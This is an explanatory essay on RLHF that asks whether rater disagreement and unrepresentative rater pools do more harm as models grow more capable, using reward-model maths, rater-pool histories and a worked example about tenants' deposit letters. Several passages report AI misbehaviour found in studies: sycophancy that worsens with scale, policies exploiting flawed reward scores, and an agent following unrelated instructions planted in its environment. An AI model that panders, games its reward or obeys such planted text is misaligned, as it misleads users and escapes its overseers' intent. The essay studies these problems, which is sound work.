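# Do rater disagreement and rater-pool bias in RLHF stay constant in consequence as AI models grow more capable?

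## How human raters shape a model, and why two of their flaws are called independent of capability

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgments of the models' outputs. A language model trained only to predict text will continue whatever text it receives, so it may not answer a question it is given. Developers therefore pay people, known as raters, to compare the model's outputs, and then adjust the model to produce more of what the raters preferred. The method is most useful for qualities that people recognise easily but struggle to define, such as helpfulness or tact.

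Relying on human raters has two weaknesses. Raters disagree with one another, and the group that a developer hires seldom resembles the people who will use the model or live with its effects. People often describe both weaknesses as independent of capability, meaning how well the model performs difficult tasks, because a stronger model does not make raters agree or change who they are. Whether the consequences also stay the same as models improve is a harder question, and the answer depends on how raters' judgements shape the model's behaviour.

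### From a click to a trained model

The 2023 survey *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Casper, Davies and colleagues, divides RLHF into three steps: collecting feedback, fitting a reward model and training the policy.

Suppose a user asks for a message declining a colleague's wedding invitation. The model writes answer A, two warm paragraphs of regrets and good wishes, and answer B, two courteous lines. In the first step, raters see both and choose the better one. Each recorded choice is a label. For InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions, OpenAI used a faster variant described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). Raters ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt, and a ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons.

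Nobody can ask a rater about everything a model might write, so in the second step the developer trains another model to predict the raters' choices. This reward model reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score. The standard way to fit it uses a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model:

P(a rater chooses A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and exp is the exponential function. The chance that a rater chooses A depends only on how far A's score lies above B's. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. If three raters in four chose the long refusal, its best-fitting lead is about 1.1, the natural logarithm of 3. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025)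 explains the underlying assumption that every answer has a strength, which the observed preferences reflect with some noise. The formula has no term for the rater, so each answer gets the same score regardless of who judged it.

In the third step, the developer trains the model itself, which researchers call the policy. The policy writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The roughly 31,000 prompts that OpenAI used at this stage had no human labels. The raters' comparisons affect the policy only through the reward model's scores.

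A score learned from limited data is unreliable for unusual text, and a policy that pursues the score without restraint will drift towards unusual text. Casper and colleagues note that such models often learn to write nonsense. Developers therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the starting model. (The usual measure of the distance is the Kullback-Leibler, or KL, divergence.) *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the exact solution to this trade-off:

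new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × exp(score / β)

β sets the strength of the penalty. The ideal trained policy is the starting model with its answers reweighted by score, so an answer that the starting model would almost never write needs a very high score to become common. If the starting model writes the long and short refusals equally often, and the long one scores 1.1 higher, then with β at 1 the trained policy favours the long refusal three to one, as the raters did. With β at 0.1, the ratio is about 59,000 to one. The penalty limits how far the policy can move from the starting model to raise its score, and it applies equally whether the score is right or wrong.

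Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. They still depend on the same kind of labels, and so on the same kind of raters.

### Slips, differences of taste and unrepresentative pools

In the wedding example, a single label favouring the short refusal may be label noise, such as a rater clicking the wrong box at the end of a long shift. Such mistakes are random, and enough labels will outweigh them. If every rater prefers A and one in ten misclicks, 90% of the labels still favour A, and so does the fitted score.

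The rater may instead have meant the choice, because they find two paragraphs of regrets cloying, and this is rater disagreement. Asking four thousand people instead of forty will measure the three-to-one split more precisely but won't remove it. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on variation in human labels, treats such differences as information, on the grounds that judgments of what is better or more helpful are inherently subjective.

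Pool bias is harder to detect from the labels alone. Suppose most of the raters come from places where a long refusal is considered polite, while most of the model's users find it insincere. Even if the raters agree perfectly and never misclick, the reward model will learn a preference that the users do not share. More labels from the same pool will only reinforce that preference. Conversely, a pool that represents the users exactly may be deeply divided, because the users themselves are.

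Real datasets often give no way to tell a slip from a difference of taste. To save money, most InstructGPT comparisons were labelled by only one contractor each, and a single label cannot reveal a disagreement. Some mistakes are also systematic rather than random. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that raters of an early Anthropic assistant often preferred replies containing broken web links, even though they had been told to reward only answers that were honest as well as helpful. Presumably none of them wanted broken links, but because the error ran in one direction, a reward model can learn it as readily as a real preference.

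How much of this counts as a flaw depends on what the raters are for. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles. First, raters may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. Disagreement is then statistical noise, and the best raters are those most likely to decide as the designers would. Second, raters may supply evidence. Expertise matters if the evidence concerns a fact, but if it concerns what a community finds offensive, the spread of opinion is what needs to be measured. Third, raters may hold a kind of authority as a sample of the public, which Coyne calls a "mini-legislature". They have no claim to that authority if the sample is unrepresentative.

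A developer who only wants its own judgment copied can argue that its rater pool is not biased, because the raters do what it hired them to do. That may satisfy the developer, but it doesn't help the people the model affects, and pool bias is the gap between their preferences and the raters'.

### Who the raters were

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Candidates took a screening test that measured, among other things, how often they agreed with the researchers in flagging sensitive text and ranking answers, with a soft cut-off at 75%. Nineteen contractors later answered a voluntary survey, of whom 22% (about four people) were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Three quarters were under 35. Ouyang and colleagues called the group "clearly not representative" of the people who would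 use the model or feel its effects. They also pointed to influences besides the raters. The researchers wrote the labelling instructions, and the prompts came largely from OpenAI's customers. For most of the project, OpenAI had admitted those customers from a waitlist that began with its own employees.

One finding supports the use of this narrow pool. OpenAI hired more raters, who produced no training data and took no screening test, and they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original raters did. So the model had not merely learned the quirks of forty people. But the new raters came from the same vendors, and even people with quite different values could agree that InstructGPT was better than the raw GPT-3.

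In the same year, Anthropic by contrast recruited mainly US-based workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and about 20 of them produced roughly 80% of the data. The researchers chose whom to keep by the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model. They did not filter by agreement, and agreement between raters and researchers was only about 63%. They also largely let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Casper and colleagues report that 68% of the raters were white. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) compares a related pool, 324 US workers who tried to provoke harmful replies, with the census. The pool was close to the population in its share of white people (79% against 75.8%), but 66% had a college degree, against 32.9% of the population.

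The pattern predates 2022. Five of the 56 contractors supplied about half the data for *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI model that answered questions by searching the web. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reported that its raters were more likely to be white and American, and said that a model's raters should include members of the groups it affects.

Little public information exists about the raters behind recent commercial models. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, searched the published documentation of six model families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen) for answers to ten questions about how developers set goals and collect labels. Nearly all the detail dates from 2022 and 2023. Chalkidis found nothing about the raters behind GPT-4 and its successors. Anthropic's documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4 mention data-work platforms that engage and manage workers,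 but don't describe the workers. Some of the newest documents don't make clear whether the developer used human labels at all.

Chalkidis allows for trade secrecy but gives more weight to other causes: developers now write mostly about reasoning and agents, they may have had little new to report about raters, and they rely increasingly on AI feedback, in which a model judges answers against written principles. AI feedback would take raters out of part of the process, but someone still has to write the principles, and Chalkidis finds that the development team most likely sets the goals on the company's behalf. In that part of the process, whose preferences count would depend on who writes the principles rather than on who is hired as a rater.

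Research projects still describe their rater pools. *PLLuM* (2025), which reports on a family of Polish language models, describes a mix of consortium members and outside contractors. The project admitted only people whose ratings of 100 test samples agreed well enough with expert labels, which again selects for agreement. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), on how AI agents should handle personal information, used 599 raters who lived in more than 20 countries and were paid £10 an hour. Broader recruitment is evidently possible, but outsiders cannot tell whether the makers of the most widely used models do it.

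### Fixability and capability

Casper and colleagues call a problem with RLHF "tractable" if better practice within RLHF could address it, and "fundamental" if addressing it would take a method that is no longer RLHF. They class choosing representative raters and getting good feedback from them as tractable, because developers can study and improve how they select and train people. They class fitting one reward function to a diverse society as fundamental. In the survey's appendix, they call this second case "trivial" and add that the limit applies to AI alignment in general, the whole effort to make AI systems act as people want. That remark doesn't fit their definition well, since leaving RLHF would not solve a problem that every alignment method shares. Still, the underlying idea is clear: better recruitment will not make people with different preferences rank answers the same way.

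In their survey, Casper and colleagues label problems "fundamental" or "tractable" by whether they can be fixed, so a fundamental problem need not stay the same as models grow more capable. A tractable problem may also grow with capability until somebody fixes it. One fundamental problem is that people judge difficult work badly, and Casper and colleagues expect this to be especially true of superhuman models. Under the tractable problem of raters' harmful opinions, they cite evidence that sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to the user's opinions, can worsen with model size.

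In the online post *Compendium of problems with RLHF* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, later a co-author of the survey, groups twenty problems and predicts how some of the groups will change as models grow more capable. Plain mistakes and the collapse into repetitive output belong to a group that "may disappear as models grow larger", while problems of incentive, such as deception, should become more salient. Segerie makes no such overall forecast for the group on human feedback. Its entry on raters quotes the claim that people make regular, predictable errors and adds that this remains true even at $50 an hour, which is a point about pay rather than model capability. The list does not name rater disagreement or rater-pool bias, but the omission means little because Segerie calls the list provisional and admits to being confused about how best to organise it.

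Neither classification, then, amounts to a claim that the two flaws are independent of capability. The case for independence is that disagreement comes from differences between people, and pool bias comes from who was hired. Three raters in four liked the long refusal, and they would have liked it whatever the size of the model that later learned from them. InstructGPT comes close to demonstrating this. OpenAI trained policies of three sizes, from 1.3 billion to 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but used reward models of only one size, 6 billion, and the same forty contractors supplied the human judgments for all three policies. Independence is a sound first approximation, though not exact, because raters judge what models write, and better models give them different things to disagree about.

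Even if the two flaws are independent of capability, their consequences could grow or shrink as models improve. Growing stakes could make them worse, because a more capable model may reach more people and take on weightier tasks. A tilt that is harmless in wedding refusals could then do real damage in medical or political answers that millions of people read, even if the tilt itself had not grown. But a more capable model might also be better at inferring intent. OpenAI asked its raters to work out what a user had meant by a clumsy prompt. A model that has read a great deal about manners and about how people fill in questionnaires might do something similar with clumsy labels, working out what the developers had hoped to teach and following that instead of what the labels literally reward. The same flawed labels would then do less harm as models improved.

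## What "constant" can mean, and the argument that consequences grow

Whether flawed labels do more harm or less as models improve depends partly on how one counts the harm. Someone who calls rater disagreement or pool bias "constant" could mean any of six things:

- (a) The flaw in the labels is unchanged. Raters split in the same proportions as before, and the pool's preferences differ from those of the affected people by the same amount.
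- (b) The trained model's deviation is unchanged. Its behaviour departs as far as before from what the affected people would want.
- (c) Harm per use is unchanged. An average use of the model does as much damage as before.
- (d) Total harm is unchanged, adding up every use in, say, a year.
- (e) Harm is an unchanged share of the model's benefit. If the benefit doubles, so does the harm.
- (f) The problem persists unless someone deliberately fixes it. More capability may make it larger or smaller but will not remove it.

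One of these claims can be true while another is false, because something new can change at each step from labels to harm. In the wedding example, the same labels produced either a moderate or an overwhelming preference for the long refusal, depending on the strength of the penalty. A model with a fixed deviation does more damage per use if people ask it about drug doses instead of wedding invitations. If the harm per use is fixed, the total still grows with the number of uses, and a fixed total becomes a smaller share of a growing benefit. Claim (f) is about causes rather than amounts. It fits pool bias, which Casper and colleagues class as tractable, though it presumably stays until developers fix it.

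### Uses, stakes and deviation

A simple model connects the amounts:

consequence = number of uses × stakes per use × deviation

Suppose an assistant helps tenants write to landlords who have kept their deposits. Its raters liked deferential letters, but most tenants need firm ones. Of the million letters it writes in a year, 2% are so deferential that the landlord ignores them, which costs each tenant £50. The harm is 1,000,000 × £50 × 0.02, or £1 million. A more capable successor trained on the same labels makes this mistake half as often, but it is popular enough to write ten million letters a year. The harm is now 10,000,000 × £50 × 0.01, or £5 million. Total harm has risen fivefold because uses rose tenfold while deviation only halved.

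| What might stay constant | Earlier model | Later model | Does it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Flaw in the labels | same labels | same labels | Yes |
| (b) Deviation | 2% of letters | 1% of letters | No, it halves |
| (c) Harm per use | £1 | 50p | No, it halves |
| (d) Total harm | £1 million | £5 million | No, it rises fivefold |
| (e) Harm as a share of benefit | 5% | 2.5% | No, it halves |
| (f) Persistence without a fix | present | present | Yes |

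The share of benefit is based on the assumption that an average letter is worth £20 to the tenant in both years. If the better model's letters were worth £40, the share would fall further, to 1.25%. It would stay at 5% only if the average value dropped to £10.

Growth rates make such comparisons easier. If g stands for the change in a quantity's natural logarithm, the multiplication becomes an addition:

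g(consequence) = g(uses) + g(stakes) + g(deviation)

For the tenants' letters this gives 2.30 + 0 − 0.69 = 1.61, which is the logarithm of 5. For small changes, ordinary percentages are close enough. If uses grow by 3% and stakes by 2%, deviation has to fall by about 5% to keep total harm steady. To offset the tenfold rise in uses, deviation would have had to fall from 2% of letters to 0.2%. Total harm can grow even as a flaw becomes less frequent. If the pattern in the example repeated over three generations of model, only 0.25% of letters would go wrong, but the yearly harm would reach £125 million.

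The formula multiplies averages, so it doesn't account for where the mistakes fall. Suppose half the letters concern £10 and half £90. The average is still £50, but if every over-deferential letter concerns £90, the average loss per letter is £1.80 instead of £1. The exact formula adds the covariance of stakes and deviation to the product of their averages. A developer who removes deviation from casual chat but leaves it in medical advice will therefore reduce the harm by less than the fall in average deviation suggests.

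Measuring deviation also requires a standard, and people who disagree don't share a single one. If a quarter of tenants prefer a deferential letter, a model that writes only firm ones goes against their wishes every time. Unless the model can tell tenants apart, training cannot bring its average deviation to zero. How much of the remaining deviation counts as harm is partly a moral question. Coyne notes that people often think majority rule gives even the losers a reason to comply, particularly if a series of votes gives them other chances to win. A minority that loses on every issue has less reason to accept the result, and people whom the rater pool never represented have even less.

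### What to hold fixed

If the better letter-writing model had replaced the old one without attracting new users, total harm would have fallen from £1 million to £500,000. In the example, it did attract new users, and total harm rose to £5 million. The model's greater capability therefore reduced harm with all else held fixed, even though total harm grew as capability did.

An engineer choosing between two models for the same job needs to compare them with all else fixed. Someone forecasting harm needs to predict what will actually happen, including the additional users and wider delegation that greater capability brings. But some new users come because the price fell or the assistant was already on their phone, and harm from their use is weak evidence of capability's effect.

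Researchers can rarely hold everything except capability fixed. OpenAI came close with InstructGPT's three policies, but most studies compare finished models from different developers. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) gave 26 chat models a capabilities score, which combined twelve standard benchmarks along the dimension on which the models differed most. It then correlated the models' rankings on this score with their rankings on safety tests, and treated a correlation below 40% as low. The correlations were −37%, 29% and 33% for three tests of social bias and −67% for the sycophancy test, where a negative correlation means that more capable models tended to do worse.

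The low correlations are evidence against the idea that capability largely determines social bias, but they do not show that deviation is constant. A rank correlation does not measure how large the differences between models are, and the developers used different training data and different raters. The tests also covered stereotypes and discrimination, which may have little to do with a rater pool's preferences.

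Even the direction of a trend can depend on what one means by capability. *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 18 models with human survey answers and found that the models leaned towards socially approved and harm-averse answers. This bias grew with model size but was slightly weaker in more capable models, though capability explained only a small part of the differences. Different biases can also follow different trends within one study. In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models for help with gaining power or taking it from others. Biases by nationality and language showed no trend with capability, while the bias against users who presented themselves as AI agents grew.

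### The argument that consequences grow

BlueDot Impact, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, makes the case for growing consequences in an introductory article on the weaknesses of RLHF. Careless or unrepresentative feedback contributes to smaller-scale harms today, such as misinformation and bias, and the article expects those harms to grow as models become able to make higher-stakes decisions. Spelled out, the argument runs:

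1. The flaws in the labels do not shrink as models become more capable.
2. Training carries those flaws into the models' behaviour undiminished.
3. As models become more capable, people use them more, and for things that matter more.
4. Therefore the consequences of the flaws grow.

Given the product formula, the conclusion follows from the premises. Each premise is open to challenge, though.

Label flaws might shrink if developers hire a more representative pool of raters, or as random slips average out over more labels. Better hiring is a decision rather than an effect of capability, although a company that earns more from better models can more easily afford it. Some of what looks like random error is also biased in one direction. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that in PluriHarms, a collection of harm ratings, less consistent raters also tended to judge content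 less harmful (a correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and average harm rating). Collecting more labels from such raters would not remove this bias. Developers also could not easily screen these raters out in advance, because their demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency.

It is harder to show that training passes the flaws on to a model's behaviour undiminished, because a finished model's biases have several sources. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that ChatGPT models became more politically biased after RLHF, but say the exact cause is unclear. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found stronger biases about politicians, countries and companies in larger models. The same patterns appeared in models without instruction tuning, so at least some of the bias probably came from earlier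 training. However, *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) found that larger models were better at resisting cognitive biases, the systematic errors of judgment that psychologists study in people, though the gains slowed beyond 32 billion parameters. None of these findings isolates the raters' contribution. Training might also enlarge a flaw if it optimises the model more strongly for a score that is wrong.

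The argument doesn't require the flaw to pass through training "undiminished". In the tenants' example, training passed on only half as much of the flaw, and total harm still rose fivefold. A critic has to show that deviation falls faster than uses and stakes together grow, which is much harder than showing only that deviation falls.

The premise to question is therefore that uses and stakes rise as models grow more capable. The number of users may level off once most people who want an assistant have one. Developers or regulators may require a human check on the most important decisions, which would reduce the harm from each mistake. People may also use much of the new capability for trivial tasks. We need usage data rather than definitions to tell how far any of this has happened.

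Even if every premise holds, the argument supports only growth in proportion to use and stakes, which is far from catastrophe. In the online dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (2023), Eli Tyre asks John Wentworth why a reward model that is "a little off, in a predictable direction" should be catastrophic. Wentworth, who works on AI alignment theory, answers that a small error would be fine if it stayed small everywhere, but that in many situations human ratings are very far from what people want. If he is right, a model whose deviation never changed on familiar tasks could still become more harmful on average, because greater capability takes it into situations where the ratings are a poor guide, and deviation would then rise along with the stakes. Tyre accepts that an approximation that swings wildly in some regions is a big problem, but suspects that enough examples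 might pin down a concept such as happiness well enough to prevent this.

### The argument that deviation falls

The case on the other side is just as short:

1. More capable models are better at inferring the intent behind flawed labels.
2. They act on that intent instead of on what the labels literally reward.
3. Therefore deviation falls as capability rises.

Wentworth gave a version of it in *Alignment By Default* (2020). A model trained to predict a large amount of human text may already contain a usable concept of human values. When developers then train it on noisy feedback, relying on that concept may be the easiest way to score well. In the deposit example, the model would in effect treat the labels as a noisy measure of what helps tenants, and would write firm letters even though the raters had tended to favour softer ones.

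One objection is that a better learner should also learn the raters' mistakes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that because raters err in regular ways, the best explanation of their answers includes the errors. Wentworth's own account allows for this possibility. It requires labels good enough to point the model towards human values but too poor for it to work out how the raters really choose, and he acknowledges that it may be impossible to meet both conditions. He put the chance of success by this route at 10–20%, even assuming that the model has a simple internal concept of values.

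Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop RLHF, raises a deeper difficulty in Arbital's *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. A computer with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do in every situation could predict that person perfectly. Yet nobody knows a general way to work out what the person wants, because that requires deciding which actions were mistakes. Greater accuracy doesn't solve this problem, since a perfectly accurate model of the person reproduces the mistakes too. Christiano grants that simple models of error have worked well enough in narrow domains.

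A model might also infer the intent but not act on it. *No More, No Less* (2026) gave AI agents computer tasks whose surroundings contained both useful cues and unrelated instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, both since superseded, solved similar shares of tasks on a standard test (73% and 70%). But GPT-5.5 kept to the intended task in only 23% of cases, against 72% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 made more use of the helpful cues than any other model, so a failure to notice them doesn't explain the gap. It often finished the task and also carried out the unrelated instructions. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests models' readiness to take unsafe actions, found almost no correlation (about 0.10) between models' safety and users' ratings of their general quality. Neither test involved flawed rater labels, but both make it risky to assume that a model that understands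 what people want will behave well.

Intent also differs from deviation because it belongs to the developers or the raters, while deviation concerns the people whom the model affects. If the developer wanted letters that suit tenants and the raters chose badly, inferring the developer's intent reduces deviation. But if the developer or the raters sincerely thought tenants ought to be deferential, a model that understood them perfectly would still write deferential letters. Better inference may correct the raters' mistakes, but it can't account for the views of people whom neither the designers nor the raters considered.

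The argument that consequences grow and the argument that deviation falls can both be sound, and both things happen in the tenants' example. The arguments conflict only if deviation falls fast enough to offset the growth in uses and stakes, and the counter-argument as it stands does not include that claim.

A related argument is that debiasing will take no extra work, because as models come to understand concepts such as racism, people can simply instruct them not to be biased. Ren and colleagues list this among the "dubious" intuitive reasons for not working on bias. Even if such instructions work, somebody has to notice the bias and give them, so the problem persists until then, even though fixing it takes little effort.

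### Hard cases

A heavily biased model that nobody uses does zero total harm, however large its deviation becomes. The growth-rate formula can't be applied to it because zero has no logarithm, and there is no share to calculate because the model produces no benefit either. It is reasonable to call such a model harmless today, but that is a poor guide to what would happen if it were released. An average over models also depends on whether usage is counted. Martorell and colleagues report some results with every model counted equally and others with each model weighted by its share of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. One model carried 40% of that weight. The equal average describes how models behave, while the weighted average is closer to what users receive.

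The reverse case is a slight slant in a model that a billion people use. Martorell and colleagues compared requests in which a user on the Chinese side sought to weaken or take power from a target on the US side with the same requests with the sides swapped, where each side included the country's allies. Refusal rates differed by at most 1.7 percentage points. If a billion people each made one such request, a one-point difference would change ten million answers. Many small harms seem to add up to a serious wrong when the outcome depends on the total, as in an election, or when small advantages compound, though not in a case like the wedding refusals. Martorell and colleagues worry about compounding in particular, because people who gain power can use it to gain more.

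Whether slants add up also depends on their direction. In *PowerBench*, individual models refused much more in some languages than in others, but the differences largely cancelled across models. Someone who uses only one model would still be affected by that model's differences. The geopolitical slant ran the same way in American and Chinese models, so spreading users across several developers would not remove it.

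Suppose the letter-writing assistant has a tone setting that lets any tenant turn off the deference. If half of them do, and the setting works, the deviation that tenants experience falls by half, but the default doesn't change. Either figure is fair to report if it is clearly labeled. This result is consistent with the claim that the problem persists unless someone deliberately fixes it, because tenants who use the setting are fixing the problem for themselves, and those who never find it keep losing deposits. A setting helps even less when the user isn't the person affected. An employer who likes how a model ranks job applicants has no reason to change a setting that the applicants can't change themselves.

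In the last case, the harm stays fixed while the benefit grows. Suppose the assistant's mistakes cost tenants £1 million every year, while the total benefit of its letters rises from £20 million to £200 million. Total harm is constant, but it falls from 5% to 0.5% of the benefit. If every tenant has the same chance of a bad letter, this share is a sensible measure for a tenant deciding whether to use the assistant, much as deaths per mile are for comparing the safety of cars and aeroplanes.

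Harm as a share of benefit is a worse measure if the £1 million of harm always falls on the same people, such as tenants from a community whose deference a landlord reads as consent. Their losses haven't changed, and other people's gains don't compensate them. Pool bias and rater disagreement are likely to produce this pattern, since Casper and colleagues warn that when preferences differ, the majority wins and under-represented groups may lose out. For these two flaws, a falling share shows that the model's total benefit has grown relative to its harm, but the people harmed can fairly call the problem constant, or worse if total harm rises along with the benefit.

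## Whether the disagreement and the bias themselves hold steady

The argument that consequences grow assumes that the flaws in the labels do not shrink as models become more capable. Researchers have tested parts of this assumption by measuring how often raters agree and by comparing the political and cultural leanings of models of different sizes.

### Early agreement rates

In Anthropic's 2022 project, raters and researchers agreed 63% of the time. In the same year, Ouyang and colleagues reported that the raters who trained InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and additional raters about 77%. These figures put disagreement at roughly three comparisons in ten, but they don't show that the rate is constant.

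An agreement rate is harder to interpret than it looks, however. Two raters who choose between two answers at random agree half the time, so 63% is only 13 points better than chance. If every rater has the same probability p of preferring answer A, two of them agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

In the wedding example, three in four raters preferred the long refusal, which gives an agreement rate of 62.5%. A rate of 77% corresponds to a split of about 87 to 13. But the rate would also be 62.5% if raters were unanimous on a quarter of the pairs and evenly divided on the rest. The same rate can therefore result from a mild difference of taste about everything or a deep division over some topics.

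The early figures also come from different raters judging different models under different instructions, so they don't form a trend. Recent figures vary even more. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) compares agreement rates from benchmarks for AI systems that write long research reports. The four rates given as percentages ranged from 55% to 84%, although the tasks were similar and the benchmarks were at most two years apart. If an old study and a new one differ by ten points, the difference most likely comes from how researchers ran the studies rather than from the models.

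### Experts and crowdworkers

Researchers can more easily measure how much the labels depend on whom a developer hires, because two groups can judge the same answers. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examined MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models. Two crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, and two screened experts judged every comparison. The two experts gave different labels 50.1% of the time, although MultiPref's creators had assumed that raters within each group would not vary. In some of these disagreements, one expert picked a winner and the other chose a tie.

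Jha then kept only the 2,885 comparisons on which the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. Even here, the two groups gave different labels on 23.6% of comparisons and named opposite winners on 9.2%. A second dataset, MT-Bench, gave a similar result: its authors and the experts they recruited named opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 comparisons. Jha regards 9.2% as a minimum, because unanimous cases tend to be easy ones. Across the whole of MultiPref, the share ranges from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on the rule for settling splits within a group. (The lowest figure comes from treating every split as a tie, which leaves few winners to reverse.)

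Neither group represents the people a model affects, so the gap between them isn't itself pool bias. Still, hiring one group instead of the other reversed about one in eleven clear labels.

Despite these reversals, experts and crowdworkers ranked the six models in the same order. A model's place on a leaderboard depends on its average win rate, and most reversals cancel out in the average. Switching from experts to crowdworkers moved the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points. Two neighbouring models change places only if the difference between their shifts exceeds the gap between them, and the gaps on this leaderboard were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. The rankings matched partly by luck and partly because so few models were compared. Jha calculates that the closest pair had a 38% chance of swapping. With ten models spread over the same range, the chance that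 at least one would move is 86%, and with twenty it is 99.97%.

Jha expects the reversals to matter more for reward models, which learn from individual comparisons rather than from rankings, but did not train one. But a reward model also averages over many labels, so reversals that follow no pattern would largely cancel out there too, and only a consistent difference between the groups would affect what it learns. The small shifts in win rates suggest that the groups did not consistently favour different models, but they may have differed consistently in other ways, such as how much they preferred long or cautious answers.

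Replacing raters with AI judges does not avoid the choice between crowdworkers and experts. Jha asked three language models to judge a sample of the comparisons, and all three agreed more often with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 points. The reason is unclear. The models' developers may have trained them on crowdworkers' preferences, but Jha has not tested this.

### Raters who disagree with themselves

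Some apparent disagreement between raters comes from individual raters being inconsistent. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared the ratings that the same person gave to near-identical items. In PRISM, a collection of conversations with AI models that a diverse group of participants scored out of 100, the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of such pairs. In PluriHarms, 29% of the ratings for prompts with the same meaning differed by more than 15 points. One PRISM participant scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. One PluriHarms rater gave harm ratings of 100 and 0 to two phrasings of the same request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

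Ghafouri and colleagues took 44 cases from PRISM in which the same person had given very different scores to identical exchanges, and sorted them by likely cause. They judged that in 57% the person had no real view to express, as with the greetings, and that in 32% the person had formed a view on the spot from whatever seemed important at the time. They attributed only one case to a genuine preference that had not yet settled. Because the researchers selected the cases for being inconsistent, these shares describe the kinds of instability, not how common it is. They do make it harder to separate slips from differences of taste, because if a rater's answers vary from day to day, two raters can disagree without valuing different things.

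The less consistent PluriHarms raters also tended to judge content less harmful, so their inconsistency affects the totals. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They acknowledge that it is unknown whether this filtering would improve a reward model. It could remove sincere but permissive views along with careless ones.

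The PluriHarms raters judged people's requests, not a model's answers, so their inconsistency didn't depend on any model's capability. Another possible flaw, so far only a hypothesis, doesn't depend on it either. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that long exposure to distressing material may change what raters prefer, for instance by making them favour replies that offer immediate reassurance. If a fraction f of the labels come from raters affected in this way, and the effect raises their chance of choosing the reassuring reply by δ, the overall preference shifts by f × δ. With f at 20% and δ at 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47, and collecting more labels under the same conditions doesn't correct it.

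Shared working conditions would also make a rater pool less informative than its size suggests. In a hypothetical example from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and judgments within a group have a correlation of 0.1. Their labels then carry about as much information as those of 48 independent raters. The existing evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation. Testing the hypothesis directly would require records of what each rater had seen, and those records are not public.

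### Whether experts and detailed guidelines help

Ball (2025) makes the clearest claim that disagreement is constant. In *CAPE*, Ball argues that developers should train models on explicit, checkable rules instead of preferences, because raters disagree on 30–50% of subtle comparisons and these rates "remain constant even with expert annotators and detailed guidelines". Ball cites Anthropic's 2022 paper on its early assistant for the range. That project's 63% agreement (37% disagreement) fits the range, but one project with one rater pool can't show that a rate stays constant. Ball gives no data comparing experts with other raters.

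On guidelines, Ball's own experiment points the other way. Five raters judged 500 model outputs under three sets of instructions:

| What raters had to decide | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Whether the output was good medical advice | 63.2% |
| Whether it recommended only approved drugs and flagged reasons not to take them | 84.7% |
| Whether it broke a rule that a computer could check | 98.9% |

The specific instructions removed most of the disagreement, but arguably by giving raters a different question. Two doctors might agree that an answer mentions only approved drugs and still disagree about whether it is good advice. Someone also has to choose that test, and the choice can be as contested as the labels it replaces. So guidelines can reduce disagreement about labels, but some of it may move to the people who write the guidelines. Ball accepts that some qualities, such as humour and beauty,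 will still need preference judgments.

The claim about experts has held up better than the evidence Ball offers for it. The experts in MultiPref disagreed half the time. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) recruited ten AI safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience in the field, to score research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6 using a detailed rubric. When they worked alone, their preferences between two proposals matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

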